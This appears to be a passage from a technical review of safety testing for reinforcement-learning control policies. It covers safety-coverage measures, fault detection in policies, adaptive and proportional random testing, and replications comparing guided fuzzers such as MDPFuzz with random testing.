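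A narrower search can also find more failures. In Coop Navi, He and colleagues compared CureFuzz with a test generator based on a diffusion model, the kind of network used in many image generators. The test generator found 185 failures and CureFuzz found 85, but the test generator's failures clustered near the edges of the permitted area, while CureFuzz's were spread more widely.

Neither MDPFuzz nor CureFuzz uses failures as seeds, which keeps them from exploring further into an unsafe region once they find it. It also means that a passing seed just outside the region stays in the pool, so the search can repeatedly cross the same part of the boundary without revealing how far the region extends.

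## Safety coverage: how much of the danger has been found

Ordinary coverage metrics count the states, actions or test cases that a set of tests has exercised, whether or not any of them is dangerous. If a policy fails from 0.5% of its possible starting states, tests that cover 99% of those states can still miss every failure, because the failing states may all be in the untested 1%. Safety coverage is meant to measure how much of the danger the tests have found. Researchers haven't settled on a definition, but there are four main candidates.

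### Four possible measures

Region share is the fraction of the unsafe region U that the tests have found. A single failed test is only a point, so the tester has to choose a distance r and count everything in U within r of a failed test as found:

region share = size of the part of U within r of a failed test / size of U

Boundary share is the fraction of the edge of U that the tests have located. An engineer may care more about the edge than the interior, because the edge determines where the policy is safe to use.

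To measure violation range, the tester starts with a list of safety limits, such as a maximum speed or a minimum gap to the next car. The tester then expresses each result as a proportion of its limit, sorts these proportions into bins and reports the fraction of bins that contain a result. Ten runs that each exceed the speed limit by 5% fill one bin, while three runs that exceed it by 5%, 30% and 80% fill three.

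The number of kinds of failure is the number of groups that remain after the tester puts similar failures together.

| Measure | What the tester needs to know |
|---|---|
| Region share | The whole unsafe region |
| Boundary share | The whole edge of the unsafe region |
| Violation range | The safety limits, and the worst violation worth counting |
| Kinds of failure | A rule for deciding which failures are alike |

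Region share and boundary share divide by the full extent of the danger, so a tester who could calculate them exactly would not need further tests. Violation range and the number of kinds of failure can be calculated without a map of U but are harder to interpret. A perfectly safe policy never reaches a bin above the limit, so a low violation range can mean either a good policy or a poor search. The number of kinds of failure has no denominator, so a tester who finds five kinds can't tell whether those are all of them or five out of fifty.

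### A map of one unsafe region

The Lunar Lander map by Mazouni, Gotlieb and colleagues is a rare case where the unsafe region is known. They made it to find out why fuzzing did no better than random testing on this task. Each force component ranges from −1,000 to 1,000, so the map's four million evenly spaced points are about one unit apart. Roughly 20,000 of them are failures.

Suppose a tester runs 5,000 random test cases and gets 25 failures. If each failure accounts for only one point on the map, the region share is 25 / 20,000, or 0.125%. The tester also tried 0.125% of all the map's points, and we would expect the two shares to match in random testing.

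The share of the failing region that counts as found is much larger if points near each failed test are included. A circle with a radius of 5 units around a failed test contains 81 points of the map, so 25 failed tests cover at most 2,025 failing points, or 10% of the region. With a radius of 10 units, the maximum is about 40%. Both shares would be lower if some circles overlapped or contained safe points. The share is therefore hard to interpret unless the tester also reports the radius.

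The map applies only to one policy, one landscape and one setting of the simulator's random numbers. Even a coarse grid over BipedalWalker's 15 numbers would require 10¹⁵ runs, or about three million years at a tenth of a second per run. In CARLA, trying only two values for each of 66 numbers would require 7 × 10¹⁹ runs, or about 40 trillion years at 18 seconds per run.

The tester can still estimate the size of the unsafe region from the failure rate in random testing. The tester can also estimate what share of that region has been found by drawing new random failures and checking how many lie close to earlier ones. But in many dimensions, hardly any will. In BipedalWalker, random testing found about 8,000 failures in twelve hours. If the 15 numbers are treated as continuous and each is scaled to run from 0 to 1, balls of radius 0.3 around all these failures together cover at most 0.3% of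 the unsafe region.

### Faults and hopeless states

Region share also depends on which failures belong in U. A spacecraft that starts too low and too fast will crash whatever its policy does. Eniser, Gros and colleagues, in *Metamorphic Relations via Relaxations*, took states from which a Lunar Lander policy had failed and searched for a way to land safely from each. At least half of the failures were unavoidable. They generated the states by random walks of up to 25 steps, which may have put the craft in dangerous states that the policy would not have reached on its own. The share of unavoidable failures could be lower when a tester alters only the start of the episode.

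In one testing method, a state reveals a bug if the policy is more likely to fail from it than the best possible policy would be. The best policy is usually unknown, so the method compares the policy's results in an easier and a harder situation. In a highway task, for example, it adds a car to the scene. If the policy crashes less often in the busier scene, it must be making mistakes in the emptier one. The highway task was small enough to calculate exactly which test states revealed bugs, and the method found an average of 553 of the 589. But it can miss bugs if the policy is equally bad in both scenes.

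Jain, Sherbakov and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Safety Testing in Non-Deterministic Planning*, look for faults in a policy's decisions. They call a state safe if some policy could be guaranteed to avoid failure from there, whatever happens by chance, and unsafe otherwise. A fault is an action by the tested policy in a safe state that can lead to an unsafe one. If a car accelerates towards a wall, the fault is the action after which braking is no longer certain to prevent a crash. Earlier actions, even reckless ones, aren't faults if they left a guaranteed way to avoid the crash.

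The method has three steps:

1. Find a run that ends in failure. Where chance allows several next states, favour those that seem closest to breaking the safety rule.
2. Go backwards through the run and determine whether each state was safe.
3. Report every action that could lead from a safe state to an unsafe one.

The second step is the hardest, and Jain and colleagues developed an algorithm called TarjanSafe for it. The algorithm tries the available actions in a state one by one and accepts an action only if every possible next state is safe, which it checks in the same way. If no action passes, the state is unsafe. A state that breaks the safety rule fails the check, and a goal state passes. If the search returns to a state it is already checking, it has found a loop. A policy that can go round a loop forever without failing is safe, so the algorithm provisionally accepts the loop until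 it has checked all the exits that chance could force the policy to take. It stores its answers and reuses them when checking earlier states in the run.

TarjanSafe was compared with adapted versions of three standard planning algorithms: value iteration, LRTDP and LAO*. These assign a penalty to failure and update the value of each state until the values stop changing. Value iteration almost always ran out of memory. TarjanSafe was generally faster than LRTDP and LAO*, although LRTDP did slightly better on the hardest proofs that a state was unsafe. Most checks of single states took a fraction of a second.

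TarjanSafe identified at least one fault in 86% of the failed runs, and usually exactly one. A run that starts in a safe state and ends in failure must contain a fault, because it becomes unsafe somewhere along the way. In the other 14%, either the starting state was already unsafe or the algorithm didn't finish. A run can contain more than one fault because a risky action can turn out well by chance and be followed by another fault later.

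A restricted version of the check determines whether a policy could stay safe while departing from the tested policy at most r times in any run. If one can with r = 1, changing a single decision per run is enough to stay safe. Knowing this would be useful for repairs, but one change was not enough for a considerable share of the avoidable failures.

These algorithms need a model that lists every possible next state, which a driving simulator like CARLA does not provide. The test problems were sliding-tile puzzles, trucks on a line and small control tasks such as balancing a pole.

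### Boundary states

A fault can only occur in a state where safety is still possible but one wrong action can make it impossible. Tappler and colleagues (2022), in *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning*, call these boundary states and test policies by starting them there. They count a state as hopeless only if every policy is certain to fail from it, whereas Jain and colleagues count a state as unsafe if no policy can guarantee success. If a coin toss decides whether the car crashes, the state before the toss is unsafe by Jain's definition but not hopeless by Tappler's.

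This boundary differs from the edge of U because boundary states depend only on the environment. The edge of U separates the starts where a particular policy passes from those where it fails, so it moves when engineers retrain the policy.

Tappler and colleagues find boundary states with a depth-first search that doesn't involve the policy. The search tries one action after another, backtracking whenever it reaches an unsafe state, until it finds a route to the goal. The boundary states are the states on that route where it had to backtrack. In a random environment, the search repeats each action enough times to see the rare outcomes. To have a 90% chance of seeing an outcome with probability 0.1, it needs 22 repetitions.

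Each test replays the route up to a boundary state and then lets the policy take over for 40 steps. Among policies trained to play the video game Super Mario Bros., the one with the most available actions failed in about 38% of these tests, while one that could only run and jump to the right failed in 10%. Starting slightly before or after the boundary states revealed further failures.

A tester could report the share of known boundary states from which the policy escapes. But the search follows a single route, so it finds only the boundary states along it. The policy might also never enter some of these states in its own runs, so the 38% measures how well it recovers from danger, not how often it fails.

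### What a second policy can confirm

For large simulators, Kang and colleagues use the less compute-intensive check described earlier, counting a failure only if a second policy succeeds from the same start. As the second policy in each environment, they chose the one with the lowest failure rate in random testing. That rate was zero in MountainCar and BipedalWalker.

In a deterministic environment, a success by the second policy proves that the failure was avoidable, but a second failure doesn't prove that it was unavoidable, since a third policy might have succeeded. In CARLA, the second policy fails from 2.5% of random starts and the policy under test from 7.2%. If the policy under test fails from every start where the second policy fails, the check discards about a third of the failures. The proportion could be higher for a fuzzer, which looks for difficult starts. The check may also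 discard an entire kind of failure. For instance, if neither policy was trained in fog, both may crash in it, and the tester would wrongly conclude that the crashes were unavoidable.

In a random environment, the second policy can succeed by luck where a better policy fails. Suppose one route leads to a crash 1% of the time and another 5% of the time. If the better policy takes the safer route and crashes, while the second policy takes the riskier route and gets through, the check counts the crash as a flaw in the better policy. Eniser and colleagues point out this problem for comparisons that use a single random seed, but in their Lunar Lander tests, 98% of the bugs found with one seed still counted as bugs when they compared failure rates over 50 runs.

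### Tracing the edge: a stunt-driving test

*Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (Chandra Shekar, Arab and Yi, 2026) measured boundary share on a problem small enough to test completely. The manoeuvre was a J-turn, in which a car reverses, spins 180 degrees and drives on in its original direction. The controller, G-Maneuver, outputs a schedule of commands and the conditions for switching from one to the next, whereas most policies in this field choose a new action at every step.

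The test grid had six dimensions: the weather, the waiting time before the manoeuvre, the reverse speed at which steering starts, the heading at which counter-steering starts, the time of day, and how long the simulation continues afterwards. Each dimension had two to four values, which made 1,152 combinations, and the researchers ran all of them in CARLA. A run passed if the car turned 180 degrees, give or take 10, and had nearly stopped rotating and sliding by the end.

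Only 195 runs (16.9%) passed, compared with a reported success rate of 90% under development conditions. The 16.9% isn't an estimate of how often the controller would succeed on real roads, because two of the dimensions change the controller's own switching conditions.

They defined the boundary as the set of passing combinations with at least one failing neighbour, meaning a combination one step away in a single dimension. Boundary coverage is the fraction of these that a search has tested. They compared it with the Scenario Coverage Index, a weighted average over the six dimensions of the share of values that the tests have used:

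index = Σ wₖ · (values of dimension k tested / all values of dimension k)

The weights wₖ add up to 1. Four well-chosen runs would be enough for a perfect score on the index, because no dimension has more than four values.

Their search first tests the extreme combinations. Wherever one point passes and another on the same line fails, it tests the midpoint and repeats this until the passing and failing points are next to each other. It then tries points in the middle of the grid, and finally tests every neighbour of each passing point. When the researchers replayed this search on the recorded results, it stopped after 631 runs, having found 181 of the 195 passing combinations. All 195 lie on the boundary, so boundary coverage was 92.8%, while the Scenario Coverage Index was 100%.

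The search tested 450 of the 957 failing combinations, a region share of 47%. A random choice of 631 combinations would on average have included 55% of both the failing combinations and the boundary. The search is therefore much better than random testing at tracing the boundary but slightly worse at covering the unsafe region.

The 14 passing combinations that the search missed lay in two small groups surrounded by failures. Missing them would only lead an engineer to avoid some settings that work. But in a mostly safe space, the same kind of search could miss a small group of failures, which would be much more serious. The tester wouldn't know it had been missed, because calculating boundary coverage required all 1,152 runs.

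Some of the boundary is probably noise. Time of day and the length of the simulation after the manoeuvre had almost no effect on the results, so the grid amounts to 192 different conditions with six runs each. The number of passes, 195, is not a multiple of six, so at least one condition had both passes and failures.

The boundary also depends on the oracle, the rule that decides whether a run passes. The researchers' test software had a looser built-in score, which also counted turning after the manoeuvre had ended. Under that score, one pair of switching conditions did best, with 54.2% successes, but the stricter rule passed none of those runs. A real car completed both of its J-turns within the permitted 10 degrees, as the simulation had predicted. But the simulated sideways forces reached about ten times what tyres can produce, so a boundary based on force limits would not apply to a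 real car.

### Which limits, and by how much

The most detailed study of violation range is *Fuzzing the brain* (Downing, Peng and colleagues, 2025), which tested neural networks for medical implants that aim to restore some sight to blind people. The networks are encoders that convert camera images into electrical pulses for the retina or the visual cortex. They have no closed loop. The tests feed them one image at a time, and the pulses don't affect the next image, so there are no paths and errors can't build up over time.

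The study checks every output against four limits:

- A pulse must fit into the time available at its frequency.
- The charge at each electrode, calculated as pulse duration times amplitude, must stay below a maximum.
- The total current across all electrodes must stay below a maximum.
- Only a certain number of electrodes may be active at once.

For the retinal implant, the last three limits were 0.628 microcoulombs, 6 milliamps and 100 electrodes. The fuzzer alters images by shifting, rotating, blurring or brightening them. Most versions keep an altered image as a new seed only if it increases coverage.

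Downing and colleagues compared three families of strategies, with eleven coverage metrics between them. The first family consists of four baselines that use no coverage, such as completely random images. The second has five metrics that count activity in the network's neurons. The third has six new metrics, which use only inputs and outputs:

- VO-KMVP divides each quantity by its safety limit, sorts the results into K bins and counts the bins reached.
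- VO-KMVP-V does the same but only counts bins at or above the limit.
- VO-VCC records only whether the tests have stayed within each limit and whether they have broken it.
- VO-KMOC sorts the outputs themselves, such as each electrode's amplitude, into K bins over their usual range, regardless of the limits.
- I-KMIC sorts the brightness of each pixel of the input image into bins.
- I-Div-Approx sorts more abstract features of the image into bins.

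VO-KMVP is a direct measure of violation range:

coverage = bins reached / (K · (A + E · N))

Here A is the number of limits that apply to the whole implant, E the number that apply to each electrode, and N the number of electrodes. The retinal implant has 225 electrodes and two limits of each type, so the denominator is 452K. The two whole-implant limits, total current and the number of active electrodes, make up only 2K of this. Tests could therefore score above 99% without approaching either one, so a tester would do better to report each limit separately.

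The researchers ran every strategy for the same length of time and counted the violations each one found. They measured variety by how much the images that caused the violations differed, and by how much the violations themselves differed in strength and location across the electrodes. When they gave the number and variety of violations equal weight, VO-KMVP and VO-KMOC came out best for both types of implant. These two strategies found more violations, and more varied ones, than random images or the neuron metrics did.

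A baseline that repeatedly altered the image with the most violations shows why counting violations is not enough. On the cortical implant, its normalised score was 2.80 for the number of violations but −0.94 for variety. The researchers left it out of their charts as an outlier. VO-KMOC had some advantage on variety, because it rewards a wide range of amplitudes and one of the variety measures includes the spread of amplitudes.

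The researchers then used VO-KMVP to compare differently trained encoders. One original retinal encoder produced more than 500,000 violations of the pulse-time and charge limits combined. Penalising long pulses and high frequencies during training led to fewer impossible pulses but more charge violations. Penalising only long pulses reduced charge violations but increased violations of the total-current limit. A single total for all violations could hide these trade-offs.

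The same bins could work for a control policy if the tester recorded the worst value of each quantity over a run. Stopping at the first failure would be sensible, because a car that has hit a wall may then exceed several other limits.

### Counting kinds of failure

Many papers report the number of unique failures, but failures counted as unique can be nearly identical. Kang and colleagues count two failures as different if either the starting state or the path differs. Two crashes into the same obstacle from slightly different positions therefore count as two unique failures, and with continuous positions almost every failure is unique.

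Each failure is first described as a list of numbers. Principal component analysis reduces the list to fewer dimensions, keeping the directions in which the data vary most. Clustering then puts similar failures into groups, and the number of groups serves as the count of kinds of failure. This is done once for the test cases and once for the paths. In BipedalWalker, two failures from one group of paths were forward falls at low speed, and two from another group were backward falls. Groups can therefore correspond to real differences in behaviour, though this was a small sample.

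The number of groups depends on the rule for choosing it. Kang and colleagues use the silhouette coefficient, which compares a, a point's average distance to the others in its group, with b, its average distance to the nearest other group:

silhouette = (b − a) / max(a, b)

The average of this value over all points is close to 1 when the groups are tight and far apart. Their rule sets a 20% threshold for improvement in this average.

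Suppose a robot falls at 0, 1, 10, 11, 50 and 51 metres along a course. With two groups, {0, 1, 10, 11} and {50, 51}, the average silhouette is 0.89. With three groups, {0, 1}, {10, 11} and {50, 51}, it is 0.92. A tester who picks the highest average reports three kinds of failure. A tester who adds a group only if it raises the average by at least 20% reports two, and could never report more, because a 20% increase on 0.89 would exceed the silhouette's maximum of 1.

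The silhouette also can't show whether the failures form one group or two, because it needs a second group to calculate b. A method that starts at two groups will report at least two kinds of failure even if there is only one, which may be why so many of the benchmark's diversity scores are exactly 2.

The number of kinds of failure found depends as much on how the tester describes the failures as on the grouping rule. Grouping falls by location treats a forward and a backward fall at the same spot as alike, while grouping them by body movement does the same for two forward falls at opposite ends of the course. Further testing can also reduce the number of kinds found. In the example, falls at 20, 30 and 40 metres would fill the gap and could merge groups.

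Mazouni and colleagues suggest treating the diversity of faults as a measure of test coverage, and one version of their quality-diversity search divides a space of behaviours into fixed cells. If the tester records every cell in which a failure has occurred, the number of recorded cells can't fall as testing continues. But that number depends on the size of the cells, and halving their width can make one kind of failure count as several.

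Where Jain and colleagues' method is feasible, a tester could instead group failures by fault. A hundred crashes caused by the same wrong action in the same state would then count as one, even if they looked different. In a continuous environment, the tester would still have to decide when two states are similar enough to count as the same.

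## When spreading tests out should beat random sampling

Coverage guidance assumes that varied tests find failures sooner than tests drawn at random. Software researchers have debated this since the 1980s. Their mathematics also applies to control policies, because it requires only a space of test cases that contains an unsafe region.

### What random testing can find

If the failure rate is θ, one random test passes with probability 1 − θ, and n independent tests all pass with probability (1 − θ)ⁿ. The chance of at least one failure is therefore

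P = 1 − (1 − θ)ⁿ

If the failure rate θ is 0.5%, about the rate on the Lunar Lander map, 598 random tests give a 95% chance of finding a failure. If θ is one in a million, reaching the same chance takes about three million tests.

The formula also gives an upper limit on θ when every test passes. Setting (1 − θ)ⁿ to 0.05 gives θ = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n for more than about 30 tests. After 1,000 tests with no failures, a tester can say with 95% confidence that θ is below 0.3%. This means that if θ were 0.3% or more, at most about 5% of 1,000-test campaigns would end without a failure.

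This bound holds only if the tester draws every test independently from the distribution that defines θ and the oracle catches every failure. The policy also has to stay the same, so the count restarts at zero when engineers retrain it. Randomness in the environment doesn't invalidate the bound as long as each run uses fresh random numbers. If the tester fixes one random seed for all runs, the bound covers only that seed. A fuzzer's tests aren't independent draws, so 5,000 fuzzing runs without a failure don't show that θ is below 3/5,000.

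### One test in every cell

Suppose a tester divides the space into 100 equal cells and runs one random test in each. The alternative is to run 100 random tests drawn from the whole space. In each row of the table, 1% of the space is unsafe.

| Where the failures are | Chance of finding one, one test per cell | Chance with 100 random tests |
|---|---|---|
| They fill one cell | 100% | 63% |
| They fill half of each of two cells | 75% | 63% |
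| They make up 1% of every cell | 63% | 63% |

Weyuker and Jeng (1991) proved in *Analyzing partition testing strategies* that spreading tests across equal cells, with the same number in each, is never less likely to find a failure than random testing. The chance that all tests pass under spreading is the product of the cells' pass rates, 1 − θᵢ. These rates always average 1 − θ, and a product of numbers with a fixed average is largest when they are all equal. Spreading is therefore least likely to find a failure when every cell has the same pass rate, and in that case it does as well as random testing.

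Both methods find nθ failures on average, which is one in this example. When the failures fill one cell, spreading finds exactly one every time, while random testing finds none in 37% of campaigns and two or more in 26%. Spreading makes the number of failures found vary less between campaigns but doesn't raise the average, so an experiment that compares only the average number of failures would not show this advantage.

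Spreading tests evenly across cells can do worse than random sampling when the cells differ in size. Suppose one cell covers 90% of the space, another covers 10%, and each gets five tests. If an unsafe region covering 1% of the space lies inside the large cell, the chance of hitting it is 5.4%, compared with 9.6% for ten random tests, because half the spread-out tests go to the small cell. If the unsafe region lies inside the small cell instead, spreading raises the chance to 41%.

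Chen and Yu (1994), in *On the relationship between partition and random testing*, extended Weyuker and Jeng's results. Their work led to proportional sampling, a rule that gives each cell tests in proportion to its size. Here that means nine tests in the large cell and one in the small. The chance of finding a failure is then very slightly above random testing's 9.6% if the failures are in the large cell, and 10% if they are in the small one. Chen, Tse and Yu (2001), in *Proportional sampling strategy*, report a proof that no other allocation is at least as good as random testing wherever the failures lie. The 3/n bound also remains valid under proportional sampling, because all n tests are no more likely to pass than under random testing.

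In practice, each cell's share of the tests is rarely a whole number, so Chen and colleagues put one test in every cell and then give each further test to the cell with the fewest tests for its size. On published programs with deliberately inserted errors, putting one test in each of n equal cells improved modestly on random testing, by about 7.5% on average and 27% at best. *PSALM* (2025) examines whether the guarantee also holds for metamorphic testing, in which a tester compares runs on related inputs instead of judging each run separately.

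Proportional sampling is a cautious choice for a tester who knows nothing about where the failures are. Suppose instead that the cells are ten kinds of weather. Clear weather makes up 99% of the space, and for each kind there is an independent 1% chance that the policy fails every test in it. Ten random tests have about a 1.1% chance of finding a failure, because nearly all take place in clear weather. Running one test in each kind of weather raises the chance to 9.6%.

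A fuzzer that draws most of its tests from a few seeds also gives up the guarantee by design. It can do far better than random testing if those seeds lie near an unsafe region, and far worse if they don't. Hamlet and Taylor (1990), in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, found that dividing the space had little value compared with random sampling, and called the result counterintuitive.

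### Why many dimensions weaken the effect

Spreading tests out works best when a cell is small enough to fit inside the unsafe region, and cells that small are harder to achieve as the number of dimensions grows. Suppose a tester runs 64 tests and 1.6% of the space is unsafe, the failure rate Kang and colleagues estimated for BipedalWalker. Random testing then has a 64.4% chance of finding a failure.

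If two numbers describe each test case, 64 tests can be spread over an eight-by-eight grid, one per cell. A square unsafe region of this size is slightly wider than a cell. If the region is in a corner of the space, it covers a whole cell, so spreading the tests out is certain to find it. If it is split evenly across four cells, the chance of finding it is still 69%.

With 15 numbers, a cube with 1.6% of the volume spans 76% of each range, and the 64 tests can halve only six of the 15 ranges. If the cube sits in a corner, one test per cell raises the chance of hitting it from 64.4% to 64.6%. If it sits in the centre, there is no gain. If falls depended on only two of the 15 numbers, dividing those two ranges into eight parts each would restore the advantage, but the tester would have to know which two.

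### Adaptive random testing

Adaptive random testing spreads tests out without using cells. In ordinary programs, inputs that cause failures tend to lie next to each other in blocks or strips. A test case far from all those that have passed is therefore a better bet than one close to them. Chen, Kuo and colleagues (2009), in *Adaptive Random Testing*, give the original procedure:

1. Run one random test.
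2. Draw several random candidates, usually ten.
3. Measure the distance from each candidate to the nearest test already run.
4. Run the candidate with the largest such distance and discard the others.
5. Return to step 2 until a test fails or time runs out.

On 12 numerical programs with inserted errors, spreading tests out usually found the first failure with 30–50% fewer tests than random testing. Later variants spread tests in quite different ways and achieved reductions in the same range. Chen and colleagues explain this with a proof that even a tester who knows the size, shape and orientation of the unsafe region can't cut the average number of tests by more than half without some information about its location.

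In the example with 100 cells, if one cell is unsafe, random testing takes 100 tests on average to find it, because it often repeats cells. Trying each cell only once takes 50.5 tests on average. Avoiding repeats can't save more than about half the tests, because the tester still doesn't know which untried cell to test next. This limit doesn't apply to fuzzers that use reward, such as MDPFuzz, because a reward that falls near the unsafe region can guide them towards it.

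### The dispute over cost

Comparing methods by the number of tests they need ignores the time spent choosing those tests. In *Adaptive random testing: an illusion of effectiveness?*, Arcuri and Briand (2011) used 3,727 programs with inserted faults and nearly ten trillion test cases. On a simple program that classifies triangles, random testing found failures within a few milliseconds, while the distance calculations made adaptive random testing prohibitively slow. With a small, fixed number of tests, adaptive random testing was only slightly more likely to find a failure. They also objected that earlier studies had relied on simulations or on programs with unreasonably high failure rates.

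The methods they criticized included one for object-oriented programs from Bertrand Meyer's group. It needed fewer tests to find the first fault but took 1.6 times as long. In *Testing insights*, Meyer (2011) conceded their main point, that the number of faults found over time matters more than the number of tests. But he rejected the evidence from inserted faults, because swapping a plus sign for a minus doesn't resemble the logical errors that programmers make. This objection matters less for learned policies, whose failures come from training and don't have to be inserted.

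*A Survey on Adaptive Random Testing* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 140 papers and concluded that the method makes sense when choosing a test takes considerably less time than running it. It works best when failures are rare, the input has few dimensions, and the unsafe regions are few and compact. Most of the simulations reviewed had no more than four dimensions, so they are weak evidence about a terrain described by 15 numbers.

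A triangle program runs almost instantly, whereas a CARLA episode takes about 18 seconds. Choosing each of n tests from ten candidates requires about 5n² distance calculations. For the 2,400 or so random tests that fit into twelve hours of CARLA, that is 29 million calculations, which take a few seconds at ten million per second. For 445,000 BipedalWalker tests, it is about a trillion calculations, which would take more than 27 hours at the same rate, over twice as long as running the tests.

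There are faster methods. *Toward Cost-effective Adaptive Random Testing* (Huang, Cui and colleagues, 2023) describes one that sorts earlier tests into buckets so that nearby tests probably share one, then looks for a candidate's nearest neighbour only in its own bucket, so it may miss the closest one. In simulations and on more than 30 programs, this method found failures about as well as the original and generally needed less computation, especially in many dimensions.

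### Prior Random Testing

Prior Random Testing adds the missing information about where failures are likely. Lin and colleagues assume that a policy is most likely to fail where its task is hardest, and that a tester can identify the hardest starts from the task itself. In Cart Pole, these are at the edges of the permitted range, where the cart is off-centre and moving fast with the pole tilted. In Lunar Lander, they are the starts with the strongest initial push. In MountainCar, the hardest start is standing still near the bottom of the valley, which is in the middle of the permitted ranges of position and velocity. Lin and colleagues still spread their tests over the whole space because a policy can pass a hard test and fail an easier one.

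The tester prepares the search and then generates the test cases as follows:

1. For each number in the test case, choose the value at which the task is hardest. If it isn't at an end of the range, define a mapping that moves the ends there. For MountainCar, the mapping reverses each half of the range, so that the ends and the middle change places.
2. Draw the first test case at random.
3. Generate each further test case one number at a time, with the gap-filling procedure described earlier. A confidence setting λ determines how close each value is to the middle of its gap, or to the end of the range if the gap is there.
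4. Apply the mapping to the finished test cases.

The mapping is needed because the gap-filling procedure favours the ends of a range, where a new test has an earlier one on only one side. The method doesn't use the policy's rewards or visited states, so the tester could write the whole list of test cases before the first run.

Lin and colleagues tested four policies that failed fewer than 500 times in 100,000 random tests. They measured how long each method took to find its first failure, averaged over 20 campaigns. The second column shows the theoretical average for random testing, 1/θ.

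| Environment | Random tests, predicted | Random tests, measured | Prior Random Testing | Time, random | Time, Prior Random Testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole (4 numbers) | 442 | 492 | 63 | 15.2 s | 1.9 s |
| Lunar Lander (2 numbers) | 610 | 533 | 70 | 12.7 s | 1.6 s |
| MountainCar (2 numbers) | 1,786 | 2,177 | 444 | 10.3 s | 2.2 s |
| Humanoid (47 numbers) | 893 | 1,261 | 525 | 393 s | 166 s |

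In the first three environments, Prior Random Testing needed 80–87% fewer tests than random testing. Spreading alone can save at most half, so the assumption about location must account for much of the gain. In the humanoid task, the saving was 58% relative to random testing's measured average but only 41% relative to its predicted average. The random campaigns there were probably somewhat unlucky, since an average over 20 campaigns is typically off by about 22%. The humanoid results for CureFuzz and quality-diversity search were worse on average, but the differences were not statistically significant.

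The failures in MountainCar clustered near position −0.3, not −0.5 as assumed. MDPFuzz needed only 96 tests there, because low rewards surround the unsafe region, but it took 4.7 seconds, compared with 2.2 for Prior Random Testing. The 96 tests don't include the 2,000 random passing test cases that Lin and colleagues gave MDPFuzz as seeds. At this failure rate, 2,000 random tests have a 67% chance of including a failure, so a tester would often find the first one while still collecting seeds. In Cart Pole, every passing run earns the same reward, so rewards can't guide the search among them. MDPFuzz needed 2,341 tests there, almost five times as many as random testing.

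Policies trained with different algorithms had blocks of failures in similar places, which suggests that the locations of these blocks depend more on the task than on the policy. Other failures were scattered elsewhere, and only the even spread of tests could find those. The method is harder to apply when it isn't obvious which values are the most difficult. For example, more traffic makes a CARLA scene more difficult, but it isn't clear which position of a parked car is the most difficult.

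### The break-even rule

Let p be the share of tests that fail and v the number of tests per hour, so that a method finds p·v failures per hour. Guided search beats random testing on this count if

p_guided / p_random > v_random / v_guided

Guided testing has to gain proportionally more in failures per test than it loses in tests per hour. If a run takes t seconds and guidance adds c seconds, it has to find more than 1 + c/t times as many failures per test as random testing. With one second of guidance per test, a BipedalWalker fuzzer, whose runs take 0.1 seconds, has to find 11 times as many. In CARLA, 5.5% more is enough.

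The possible gain from guidance is also limited, because at most every test can fail. At a failure rate of 7.2%, guidance can multiply failures per test by at most 14. In an extreme case, Lin and colleagues switched off MDPFuzz's density estimate for the humanoid, where it took about 553 seconds per test and an ordinary run took 0.3. To match random sampling, guidance would have needed to find about 1,800 times as many failures per test, but at a failure rate of 0.112% it could find at most 893 times as many.

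Proportional sampling leaves the average number of failures per test unchanged, so if it adds any time per test, it finds fewer failures per hour than random sampling. It can still find the first failure sooner. Spreading tests out at best halves the number of tests needed to find that failure, so it saves time only if choosing a test takes less time than running it.

If a tester counts kinds of failure instead of failures, the break-even point also depends on the length of the campaign. Böhme and Paul (2014), in *On the Efficiency of Automated Testing*, imagine an ideal tester who divides the space into cells that are either entirely safe or entirely unsafe and tries each cell exactly once. Each test takes c times as long as a random one. In one example, c is 2 and 15 of 1,000 equal cells are unsafe, each revealing a different error. In the time it takes to run 800 random tests, the ideal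 tester finds six errors on average and random testing finds about eight. In the time it takes to run 1,600 random tests, both find about 12. After that the ideal tester leads, because most random tests repeat cells already tried.

Böhme and Paul also prove a limit on c for a tester who wants to check the cells that make up a share x of the space. Above about

1 / (e · x · (1 − x))

random testing gets there sooner on average, whatever the program. The limit is 4.1 for 90% of the space and about 37 for 99%. At 0.1 seconds per BipedalWalker run, even an ideal method could spend only 0.41 seconds per test to reach 90%, less than the 0.49 seconds that CureFuzz averaged.

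## Guided search against random sampling: the experiments

Pang and colleagues compared MDPFuzz only with a version of itself that didn't use density, so their results couldn't show whether either version was better than random testing. Mazouni and Gotlieb added random testing as a baseline in 2024, and Kang and colleagues used it again in July 2026 to evaluate five guided methods.

### Rerunning the original code

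Mazouni and Gotlieb started from the released MDPFuzz code. Besides the bugs in Coop Navi and BipedalWalker, they found that three of the four environments lacked the coverage-free version, which keeps a passing case only when its reward falls. The BipedalWalker code included it, but still calculated the density of every path and then ignored the result. When they asked about the missing versions, Pang and colleagues suggested changing the condition for joining the pool, which would leave the same wasted calculation in place. Mazouni and Gotlieb suspect that the original comparison worked this way. If so, the comparison hid the main benefit of dropping the density estimate, which is that the search runs more tests.

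They fixed the bugs, removed the unused calculations and reran both versions three times. The coverage-free version now found more failures in three of the four environments. In those three, it needed less than six hours to run as many tests as the full version ran in twelve. The full version found more failures only in CARLA. In Coop Navi, the full version found more failures, as in the original paper, only when they left in at least one bug. The bugs were therefore probably present when Pang and colleagues ran their experiments.

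### Seven environments, 5,000 tests each

Mazouni and Gotlieb then rewrote both versions from the published description. They added random testing and three more environments: Cart Pole, Lunar Lander and Taxi, a grid world in which the policy picks up a passenger and drives to a destination. Each method got 5,000 tests per campaign, which for the fuzzers included those used to collect 1,000 seeds. They ran five campaigns per method, or three in CARLA, and compared the medians.

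Both fuzzers found more failures than random testing in six of the seven environments and tied with it in Lunar Lander. But the coverage-free version found at least as many failures as the full version in every environment, including 33% more in CARLA and 175% more in ACAS Xu. The ACAS Xu figure is rough because the coverage-free version's results there varied so much between campaigns. Every method had the same number of tests, so the slow density calculation can't explain these gaps.

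More likely, the density rule let too many cases into the pool. Mazouni and Gotlieb saw that most densities were close to either zero or infinity. If nearly all are close to zero, almost every passing case counts as rare and joins the pool, so the search uses tests on seeds with no sign of danger. If nearly all are huge, the rule adds no cases and the two versions behave alike.

Poor tuning is an unlikely cause. Thresholds of 0.01, 0.1 and 1 gave similar results. In tests of 20 combinations of the number of Gaussians and the weight given to new paths, some of the smaller values helped slightly in particular environments, but no combination was best overall or justified the density estimate.

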